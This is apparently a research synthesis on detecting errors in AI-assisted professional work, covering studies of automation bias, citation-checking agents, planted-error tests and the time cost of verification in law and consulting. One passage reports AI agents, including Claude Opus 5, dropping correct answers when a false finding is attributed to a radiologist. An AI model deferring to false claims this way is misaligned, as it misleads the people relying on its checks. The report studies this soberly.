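In March 2026 a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested what people notice once they do look. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 members of the American public and gave each of them 15 AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one gave the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect, using one of three aids:

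- the full article
- the three passages that best matched the answer
- another AI's explanation of the answer

The table shows the average results. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
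| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

Accuracy and acceptance both include the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting acceptance from accuracy leaves the wrong answers people caught minus the wrong answers they accepted. If 30% of the answers were wrong and people caught a share d of those, the difference is 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d), or 0.6d − 0.3. For the AI explanations, the difference is 80.8% − 86.5%, or −0.057. So d is 0.243/0.6, which means people caught about 40% of the wrong answers.

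People with explanations accepted nearly every right answer but also most of the wrong ones, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A firm that measured only overall accuracy would miss how many wrong answers these people accepted. People with explanations were just as confident as the others, and they had more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

The explanations were a hard test because Irons and colleagues had told the AI to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Participants, however, had been told that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. A tool actually asked to look for faults might help more. But many AI tools explain their own answers in much the same way, and Blanchard and colleagues also found that explanations alone can increase reliance on wrong answers.

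But people using the passages also rejected more correct answers. On questions that required a list or a summary, accuracy was highest with the full article, although the difference from the passages wasn't statistically significant. Three passages may leave out part of what a reader needs to judge a summary.

The experiment probably overstates how many errors people would catch in ordinary work, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the material. The participants were also lay people reading short articles for general readers. Professionals know their field and have more to lose from missing an error, but their sources are longer and harder.

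### When experts see a wrong suggestion

Expertise helps less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

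*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A smaller study had more encouraging results for the most experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the marks. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

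A tool can also hurt good reviewers more than it helps weak ones. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite research on software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The software raised the detection rate by 1.6 percentage points for the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best.

The mammography results apply only partly to documents. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion has only the image and their own judgement, but a lawyer who doubts that a case exists can look it up, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for invented sources. They are more relevant to checking whether a passage supports a claim or whether a valuation is reasonable, because the reviewer can't look up the answer.

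The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble what happens in a firm, where staff may come to trust a tool after a few good weeks. But the later error rate of 30% was high, and the radiologists' decisions did not affect real patients. The studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* also did not directly test whether fluent AI prose makes automation bias worse.

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. The experiment didn't test this, but if true, it would support the view that the signer should answer for everything.

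### Errors planted in papers for peer reviewers

Peer reviewers read scientific papers before publication, usually without AI suggestions. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, to one of two kinds of training or to none. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors, or about 30%, though individual reviewers varied widely.

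Peer reviewers judge a whole paper, often in their spare time, and nobody expects them to open every reference. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a dedicated citation check would work. It is more relevant to a partner who reads a whole draft and is expected to notice whatever is wrong.

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

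Working through a checklist may help more than a reminder to use one. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers received training and used an online tool based on a list of what a clinical trial report should contain. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process had. With such a list, a reviewer can look for specific omissions. A checklist would suit a lease summary, which should always give the rent, the end date and any right to leave early. Strategic advice is harder to check this way because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

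### An AI agent that checks legal citations

In the most detailed test of software on citations, Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a set of 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from real appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a court had decided, and 258 of those were wrong. They kept 390 excerpts for the final test.

Five models looked for the errors, both with and without tools. As agents, they could look up cases in CourtListener, read the judgments and search the web, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 did best. As an agent, its detection rate, or recall (R), was 82.8%. Its F1 score was 60.5%. F1 combines recall with precision (P), the share of flags that are real errors:

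F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

F1 is high only if both are high, since a checker that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

P = F1 × R/(2R − F1) = 0.605 × 0.828/(1.656 − 0.605) ≈ 47.7%

The paper reports a precision of 47.6% for GPT-5, so slightly more than half of its flags were false alarms. Without tools, its recall was 63.1% and its precision was 42.9%.

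The agent's detection rate depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Planted fault | Example | GPT-5's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist | An impossible volume number | 100% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | Another case's name in front of the reference | 97.1% |
| Source does not support the claim | A changed account of what the court decided | 84.0% |
| Altered quotation | One or two words replaced with similar ones | 82.6% |
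| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 18.2% |

These rates average about 78% when weighted by how common each fault is in the full set, which is below the overall rate of 82.8%. Liu and colleagues may have calculated the two figures differently.

No model found more than about a quarter of the wrong pages. The missing page numbers in free databases explain much of this, but the models in Verma's test also missed many wrong pages even though they had the text of the cited page.

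The agent missed some errors because it used its steps poorly. It ran out of steps on 36.7% of excerpts, often after repeating a failed search. In other cases it stopped before checking every citation. A typical excerpt contained only two citations, so these problems would probably be worse in a full brief. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer agents may manage their steps better.

### Judging support from a supplied text

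GauntletScore's public test has 29,320 claims in 11 sets. People have labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by the source text that comes with it. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the software, report that GauntletScore caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and accepted 81.9% of supported ones, averaged over the 11 sets. The mean of those two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 79.51%.

These rates would produce many false alarms in a good document. Suppose a memo makes 100 claims and five are unsupported. The software would catch about four of the five but also flag about 17 of the 95 supported claims, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be only 18%. If half the claims were unsupported, the same software's precision would be 81%. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless the test documents contained about as many errors as the firm's own drafts.

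The results also varied greatly between sets. The questions in ExpertQA were chosen by experts, so this set is probably closer to professional advice than most of the others. GauntletScore caught 59.5% of its unsupported claims and accepted 60.5% of its supported ones, a balanced accuracy of 60%. Random guessing would give 50%, and none of the leading systems scored above 61%. On summaries of news articles, GauntletScore caught 57.9% of unsupported claims, although this set had only 57 of them. It often caught these by reading a summary one sentence at a time to find the single wrong detail.

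### Errors within a research paper

Some software looks for errors inside a document instead of comparing it with outside sources. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published AI papers. A second pass by the model removed doubtful flags. The researchers then checked 316 flags from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. These papers had already passed peer review, so the reviewers had either missed the errors or not thought them worth correcting.

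That precision is much higher than in the Princeton test, partly because of the second pass. The researchers also chose papers in which the software had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, and these may contain more errors than usual.

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The software found 60% of them. It found 66.7% of mistakes in mathematics and 61.9% in tables and figures, but 55.9% in the text and 53.8% in cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong equation.

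The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious, but the software rated only 62 of those 86 that way. A firm that used software to choose which flags a person sees could miss some of the most important mistakes.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a harder test of newer models. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some sentences and deleting others, including one that explained how a study had calculated its main result. He then tried various AI models and two commercial review tools on the papers between March and June 2026.

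GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. The worst system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the other seven were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

These percentages depend on how hard the planted errors were. Models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first version, so he made the errors subtler. He also didn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, compared with 227 from Opus 4.8, and systems that made more comments tended to find more errors. Some models may therefore have scored higher partly because they commented more readily. Litvak also used an AI model to determine which comments matched the planted errors, and he checked only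 some of the results.

None of these tests is known to have used the strongest models of late 2026, though GauntletScore may, since its makers keep its underlying models secret. Newer models would probably find more altered quotations and unsupported claims. They still couldn't open a page behind a paywall, and Litvak's results give no reason to expect that omissions will become easy to find soon.

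### People and software by type of fault

The table puts the detection rates side by side. A dash means that none of these studies measured one.

| Fault | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist | – | 100% (Liu and colleagues) |
| Name and reference do not match | – | 97% (Liu and colleagues) |
| Wrong page | – | 18% (Liu and colleagues) |
| Altered quotation | – | 83% (Liu and colleagues) |
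| Source does not support the claim | Lay people: about 74% with the full article, 81% with passages, 40% with an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | 84% (Liu and colleagues); 77% (Hobbs and Hinson) |
| Error in mathematics, a table or a figure | – | 62–67% (Bianchi and colleagues) |
| Major error in a research paper | About 30% (Schroter and colleagues) | – |
| Mixed errors in a research paper, including omissions | – | 30–71% (Litvak) |
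| Omission alone | – | No rate, but all seven errors that every system missed were omissions (Litvak) |

Only one row has figures for both people and software, and their tasks differed. The lay people assessed answers about short articles, while the Princeton agent had to find the judgments first.

The gaps in the evidence on human reviewers are surprising, because manual citation checking is the traditional safeguard and would be easy to test by planting errors. Manual checks missed errors at Sullivan & Cromwell and at Latham & Watkins, but two failures aren't enough to estimate how often reviewers miss them. A person who searches for an invented case will usually discover that it doesn't exist, but it is unclear how often reviewers do that search, especially for the last citation in a long document.

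A person with a paid database should easily be better at finding wrong page references than a software agent without one. Software is clearly better at confirming that hundreds of sources exist, because people get bored doing it. Both are weak at finding omissions, and so far only a checklist seems to help.

### Why two checkers miss more than expected

Firms often add a second check and assume it will catch most of what the first missed. Suppose software finds 80% of errors and a reviewer finds 75%. If their misses are unrelated, 20% × 25% = 5% of errors will get past both.

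Now suppose that 80 of the errors are visible faults, such as wrong names and figures, and the other 20 are omissions. The software and the reviewer each still find the same share of all the errors as before, but both are bad at finding omissions.

| | 80 visible faults | 20 omissions | All 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software finds | 95%, or 76 | 20%, or 4 | 80 |
| Reviewer finds | 90%, or 72 | 15%, or 3 | 75 |
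| Both miss | 80 × 5% × 10% = 0.4 | 20 × 80% × 85% = 13.6 | 14 |

Fourteen errors go undetected, and nearly all of them are omissions. Multiplying the overall miss rates gave an estimate of five, which was too low because some errors are harder to find than others.

Multiplying miss rates can greatly underestimate how many errors get past every system. For the 11 systems in Litvak's results, it suggests that about 0.015 of the 100 errors would be missed by all 11, but seven were, more than 400 times as many.

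A second checker can still help if it finds different errors. All the systems together found 22 more errors than GPT-5.5 did alone, but running the same model three times found nothing extra. GauntletScore gained less from combining its three models. Its balanced accuracy on a sample of claims was 80.0%, compared with 79.6% for the strictest one alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A firm should measure how many extra errors a second checker finds, and of which kinds, before relying on it.

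More errors can escape if the second checker sees the first one's verdict. In the original example, the software misses 20 errors and the reviewer should find 15 of them. If a reassuring report from the software lowered the reviewer's detection rate to 40%, as the AI explanations did for lay people, the reviewer would find only eight. Twelve errors would then escape instead of five, even if the software and the reviewer had no tendency to miss the same kinds of error.

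AI checkers can be swayed too. Roy and colleagues had AI agents answer yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images, then gave them a false finding. When a sentence attributed the finding to a radiologist, the top model tested, Claude Opus 5, abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases. When the finding came from a software tool, the model did so in one of the 13. The study was a small pilot, and the two findings reached the agent in different forms. Even so, a firm would be wise not to tell its checking software that a partner has already approved the citations.

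### A field study of practising advisers

The experiments did not involve practising advisers, the people this dispute is about, except for one study in Blanchard and colleagues' review. That study examined the quality of work by consultants at Boston Consulting Group and their reliance on AI, but not whether they checked its output.

A better study would start with copies of real AI-assisted drafts from several firms, at the point when each was ready for review. Researchers would plant errors of every kind in the table, including omissions, and randomly assign each copy to one of four checks:

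1. An adviser works alone.
2. Software works alone.
3. An adviser sees the software's results from the start.
4. An adviser finishes reviewing before seeing the software's results.

Advisers would have their usual deadlines and wouldn't know which drafts were copies. The researchers would record which sources each adviser opened, which errors they found and how many sound claims they flagged. These records would help show whether advisers missed an error because they never opened the source or because they opened it and didn't see the problem.

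To distinguish a detection rate of 75% from one of 85% by the usual statistical standards, the study would need about 250 planted errors of one kind for each check. With five per draft, that means about 50 drafts for each check, or 200 in all. It would need more drafts if some were much harder to check than others.

Comparing the third and fourth checks would show whether seeing the software's results first makes advisers miss the errors it missed. If advisers working alone rarely opened the sources, there would be little reason to rely on their signatures. The researchers could also ask a random half of the advisers to certify that they had opened every source. If those advisers opened more sources and found more errors, that would support the Tenth Circuit's approach, but if certifying made no difference, it would support the people who distrust sign-off.

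Planted errors may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the researchers should also have independent experts check every claim in a random sample of reports that the firms have already delivered. That would give a direct count of the errors that reached clients, which none of these experiments provides.

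## What checking costs and whether it uses up the time saved

Firms adopt AI largely to save time, but checking its output uses up some of the time saved. Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland, thinks that in legal work checking often uses up nearly all of it.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues roughly as follows:

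1. AI can research and draft much faster than a lawyer.
2. A model has no built-in link to the facts, and nobody can see how it reached an answer. A lawyer therefore can't tell which parts are right without checking.
3. Lawyers have strict duties, including a duty not to mislead the court, so they must check whatever they use.
4. The more important the document, the more harm a mistake would do and the more thorough the check has to be.
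5. Gains in speed therefore bring a matching increase in checking, and the net value of AI is often negligible.

LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* describes a hypothetical legal research task that would take a lawyer ten hours by hand. AI produces an answer with 25 citations, but confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours (about 19 minutes per citation) or more. According to the article, Yuvaraj doesn't think automated checks solve the problem, because they may have the same flaws.

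The net saving is the time saved minus the time spent checking, which nobody disputes. The dispute is over the fifth step, which holds only if checking takes about as much time as AI saves. Yuvaraj called this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

### Replies to Yuvaraj

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that he has no timings of lawyers at work to support it, and that he gives only one paragraph of a 28-page paper to lawyers who never go to court. Many of them draft contracts or advise companies, and a decent first draft can save them time even if they would never use AI for legal research.

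The critique adds that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that some litigators cite cases they haven't read. There is good evidence that work done without AI needs checking too. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%, and that 32% had another kind of error, which the creditor should have corrected first. The court's lawyers had an average of about four minutes to check each case.

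In a comment on the critique, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience defended Yuvaraj. Someone looking for an invented case may search for a long time before giving up, a problem that textbooks don't cause. This wastes less time now that software can look up citations and the best models invent fewer of them. The commenter also pointed out that lawyers have to check for what AI left out, and that is still slow.

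A fair comparison counts the time spent checking and reading both with and without AI. In LLRX's example, a lawyer doing the research by hand would also have to read the cases. If reading 25 cases takes eight hours however the lawyer found them, the reading isn't extra work, and AI saves the other two hours. That is still only a fifth of the job, so Yuvaraj could be right that AI adds little here.

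### Time on the clock and total time

Studies usually stop timing when someone hands over the work. To illustrate the problem, Lijo describes two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

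The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief. Suppose the client spends 40 minutes working out why the figures don't match its records, and the analyst's firm then spends 50 minutes correcting and reissuing the brief. The table is based on the assumption that the other two versions have no errors.

| | By hand | AI draft, checked | AI draft, unchecked |
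|---|---|---|---|
| Time until delivery | 90 minutes | 34 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Client's time on the errors | 0 | 0 | 40 minutes |
| Firm's time on the errors | 0 | 0 | 50 minutes |
| Total time | 90 minutes | 34 minutes | 96 minutes |

The unchecked brief takes longer in total than writing it by hand. A study that timed only the analysts would have ranked it first.

### GDPval and review time

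GDPval is a test that OpenAI built from real professional tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure left out human review. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also estimated the time with review included.

An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 published tasks, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per attempt, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert would review one attempt and, if it wasn't good enough, do the whole task by hand. The average time is then:

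4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert can keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast.

| Model | Attempts preferred to the expert's | Speed of model alone | One attempt, with review | Repeated attempts, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
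| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Experts would have been slower with GPT-4o than without AI. On these averages, a single attempt saves time only if more than about 28% of attempts are good enough (113.5 ÷ 404).

It is harsh to assume that a failed attempt is worthless, because an expert can often repair a draft. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, the gain with GPT-5 would be 3.56 times. That is also the most a perfect model working at the same speed could achieve, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each attempt. If 80% of a newer model's attempts were good enough, the original formula would give a gain of about 2.1 times.

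Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they didn't count the time someone would spend reviewing an expert's work, which makes AI look worse. They also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes AI look better. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to assess an attempt, and checking every source could take more or less time.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, used recorded times instead of a formula to compare experts doing the same 220 tasks with and without AI. Counting prompting, waiting, review and correction, those with AI spent about 23% less time. Their work also seems to have been better, since the AI model GLM 5.2 matched or beat it only about half as often as it did the unaided work. But an AI judge made those comparisons, and they don't show how many errors the experts left in.

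### Consultants and law students

The best-known warning about speed comes from an experiment with consultants that began circulating in 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, they were about 25% faster and did better work. The researchers also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo gives the results:

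| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

On average, the two AI groups were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without AI. The group with the overview saved 11.5 minutes per person but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 people. The AI saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with later (11.5 ÷ 0.245). For the other AI group, the limit was about 49 minutes. A wrong recommendation to a client would usually take far longer to deal with.

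Today's models might handle that task well, but the experiment is still a warning about any task that a model does badly without the user noticing. It doesn't show whether the consultants trusted the model too much or just saw little reason to check its work because it was only an experiment.

Studies of law students have been more favourable. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. In a trial by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students reviewed debt cases against a list of legal requirements. Those who used an AI assistant were 25.9% faster, including any time they spent checking, and 6.0% more accurate. The assistant quoted the passage behind each recommendation and highlighted it in the original file.

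How AI presents its results can greatly affect how long the work takes. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in a legal complaint cut the time for a task by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary saved no time. The paper also describes an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries against the complaints. One kind of highlighting reduced the average check from 148 seconds to 83. Some of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools.

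AI can also waste time when the work is already good. In a trial reported in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students each had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, written for Insurance Thought Leadership by a co-author of another trial, says that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work had often been slower than producing it directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers. He thought newer tools were changing this.

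None of these trials timed practising advisers checking every claim in a long document. But they show that people can save time even after some checking, which suggests that checking doesn't always use up the time saved.

### What surveys ask

The time savings reported in surveys are larger and vaguer. In a 2026 survey by 8am, a legal technology company, 38% of those who used generative AI said it saved them one to five hours a week, and another 23% said it saved them more, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information to lawyers, 62% reported saving 6–20% of their week, according to the company's *Legal AI adoption* (2026).

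These figures don't show how long anyone spent checking. Someone who drafts five hours faster and then checks for four could report saving five hours or one. The surveys' sponsors also have an interest in reporting large savings. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) notes that legal technology companies ran several of the recent surveys.

People can also be wrong about whether they saved any time. Lijo cites a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. They misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. Returning programmers in a follow-up later that year were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them. A more useful survey would ask people to separately time how long they spend drafting, checking and correcting their next finished document.

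### Who pays for skipped checks

The person who skips a check saves time, but other people usually have to deal with the errors. A client may act on bad advice or have to argue for a refund. Opposing lawyers have to search for cases that don't exist, and judges spend time on hearings and orders about them. Later readers may repeat a false claim without knowing where it came from, as newspapers did with EY Canada's report on loyalty schemes.

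Courts can make the person responsible pay some of these costs, as the Oregon court did when it awarded fees to the lawyers who had to answer a brief with AI errors. Newspapers and their readers have no similar way to charge EY for their time.

This gives firms a reason to check too little. Lijo's 12-minute check, for a draft with a 10% chance of a 600-minute error, is based on the time everyone would lose. If the firm would lose only a tenth of that time and ignores the rest, its best choice is not to check at all.

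### Tasks that gain most and least

Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes checking as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. But important facts can be quick to check. The end date of a lease may be worth millions, and confirming it takes a minute if the AI tool gives the clause. The time saved depends on how long the check takes compared with doing the task by hand.

| Task | What checking involves | Likely saving |
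|---|---|---|
| Finding a clause or figure in a long file | Opening the passage the AI cites | Large |
| Turning an adviser's own notes into a letter | Reading a letter about facts the adviser already knows | Large |
| Researching an unfamiliar point of law | Reading the cases and looking for missing ones | Small |
| Confirming that a contract never mentions something | Reading or searching the whole contract | Little or none |
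| Polishing a strong draft | Comparing every change with the original | Little or none |

The students in Worledge and colleagues' trial gained most on requirements that meant searching many pages. On some of these, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. A reader can confirm what the AI found by opening the passages it cites, but that check won't show whether it missed others, which is the danger in such tasks.

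LLRX's research example is at the other extreme, with eight hours of checking on a task that takes ten hours by hand. Even if every AI answer were good enough, the lawyer would be at most 1.25 times as fast. If one answer in five failed and the lawyer had to start again by hand, the average time would be back to ten hours.

### Hourly and fixed fees

How a firm charges affects whether checking is worthwhile for it. Suppose a job takes ten hours without AI, and the firm charges either £200 an hour or a fixed £2,000. With AI, drafting takes two hours and checking takes four.

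| | Hourly fee | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 10 hours | £2,000 | £2,000, or £200 an hour |
| AI draft, checked, 6 hours | £1,200 | £2,000, or £333 an hour |
| AI draft, unchecked, 2 hours | £400 | £2,000, or £1,000 an hour |

If the firm charges by the hour, it earns £800 for the checking, so it has a reason to check. But unless it can fill the hours AI saves with other work, it earns less than it would by doing the job by hand, so it has less reason to use AI. It could also bill for checking that nobody did. According to another Wolters Kluwer article (2026), over half the respondents to the company's survey expected AI to reduce billable hours.

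Under a fixed fee, the firm gains from using AI and also from skipping the check, which frees four hours that it could sell elsewhere for £800. The risk of a refund may not deter it from skipping the check. If an unchecked draft has a 20% chance of a serious error and the client notices half of such errors, the expected refund is £200. If the client noticed every error, it would still be only £400. The possible loss of future work is a stronger reason to check, particularly for a firm that depends on a few large clients.

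Clients may get little of the saving anyway. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the largest American law firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025, although their billable hours were nearly flat. This may be because cheaper firms use AI to win the most price-sensitive work, which leaves expensive firms with clients who will accept higher rates. Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, add that much of this shift in work between firms began before generative AI.

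A client that wants both speed and checking could pay for them separately. In the example, it might agree to £400 for the draft and £800 for the check, and pay the second amount only when the firm hands over a claim log with the supporting passages. The client would pay £800 less than the original price, and the firm would lose the second payment if it skipped the check. Someone would still have to test a few rows of the log, because the firm could fill it in without checking the claims.
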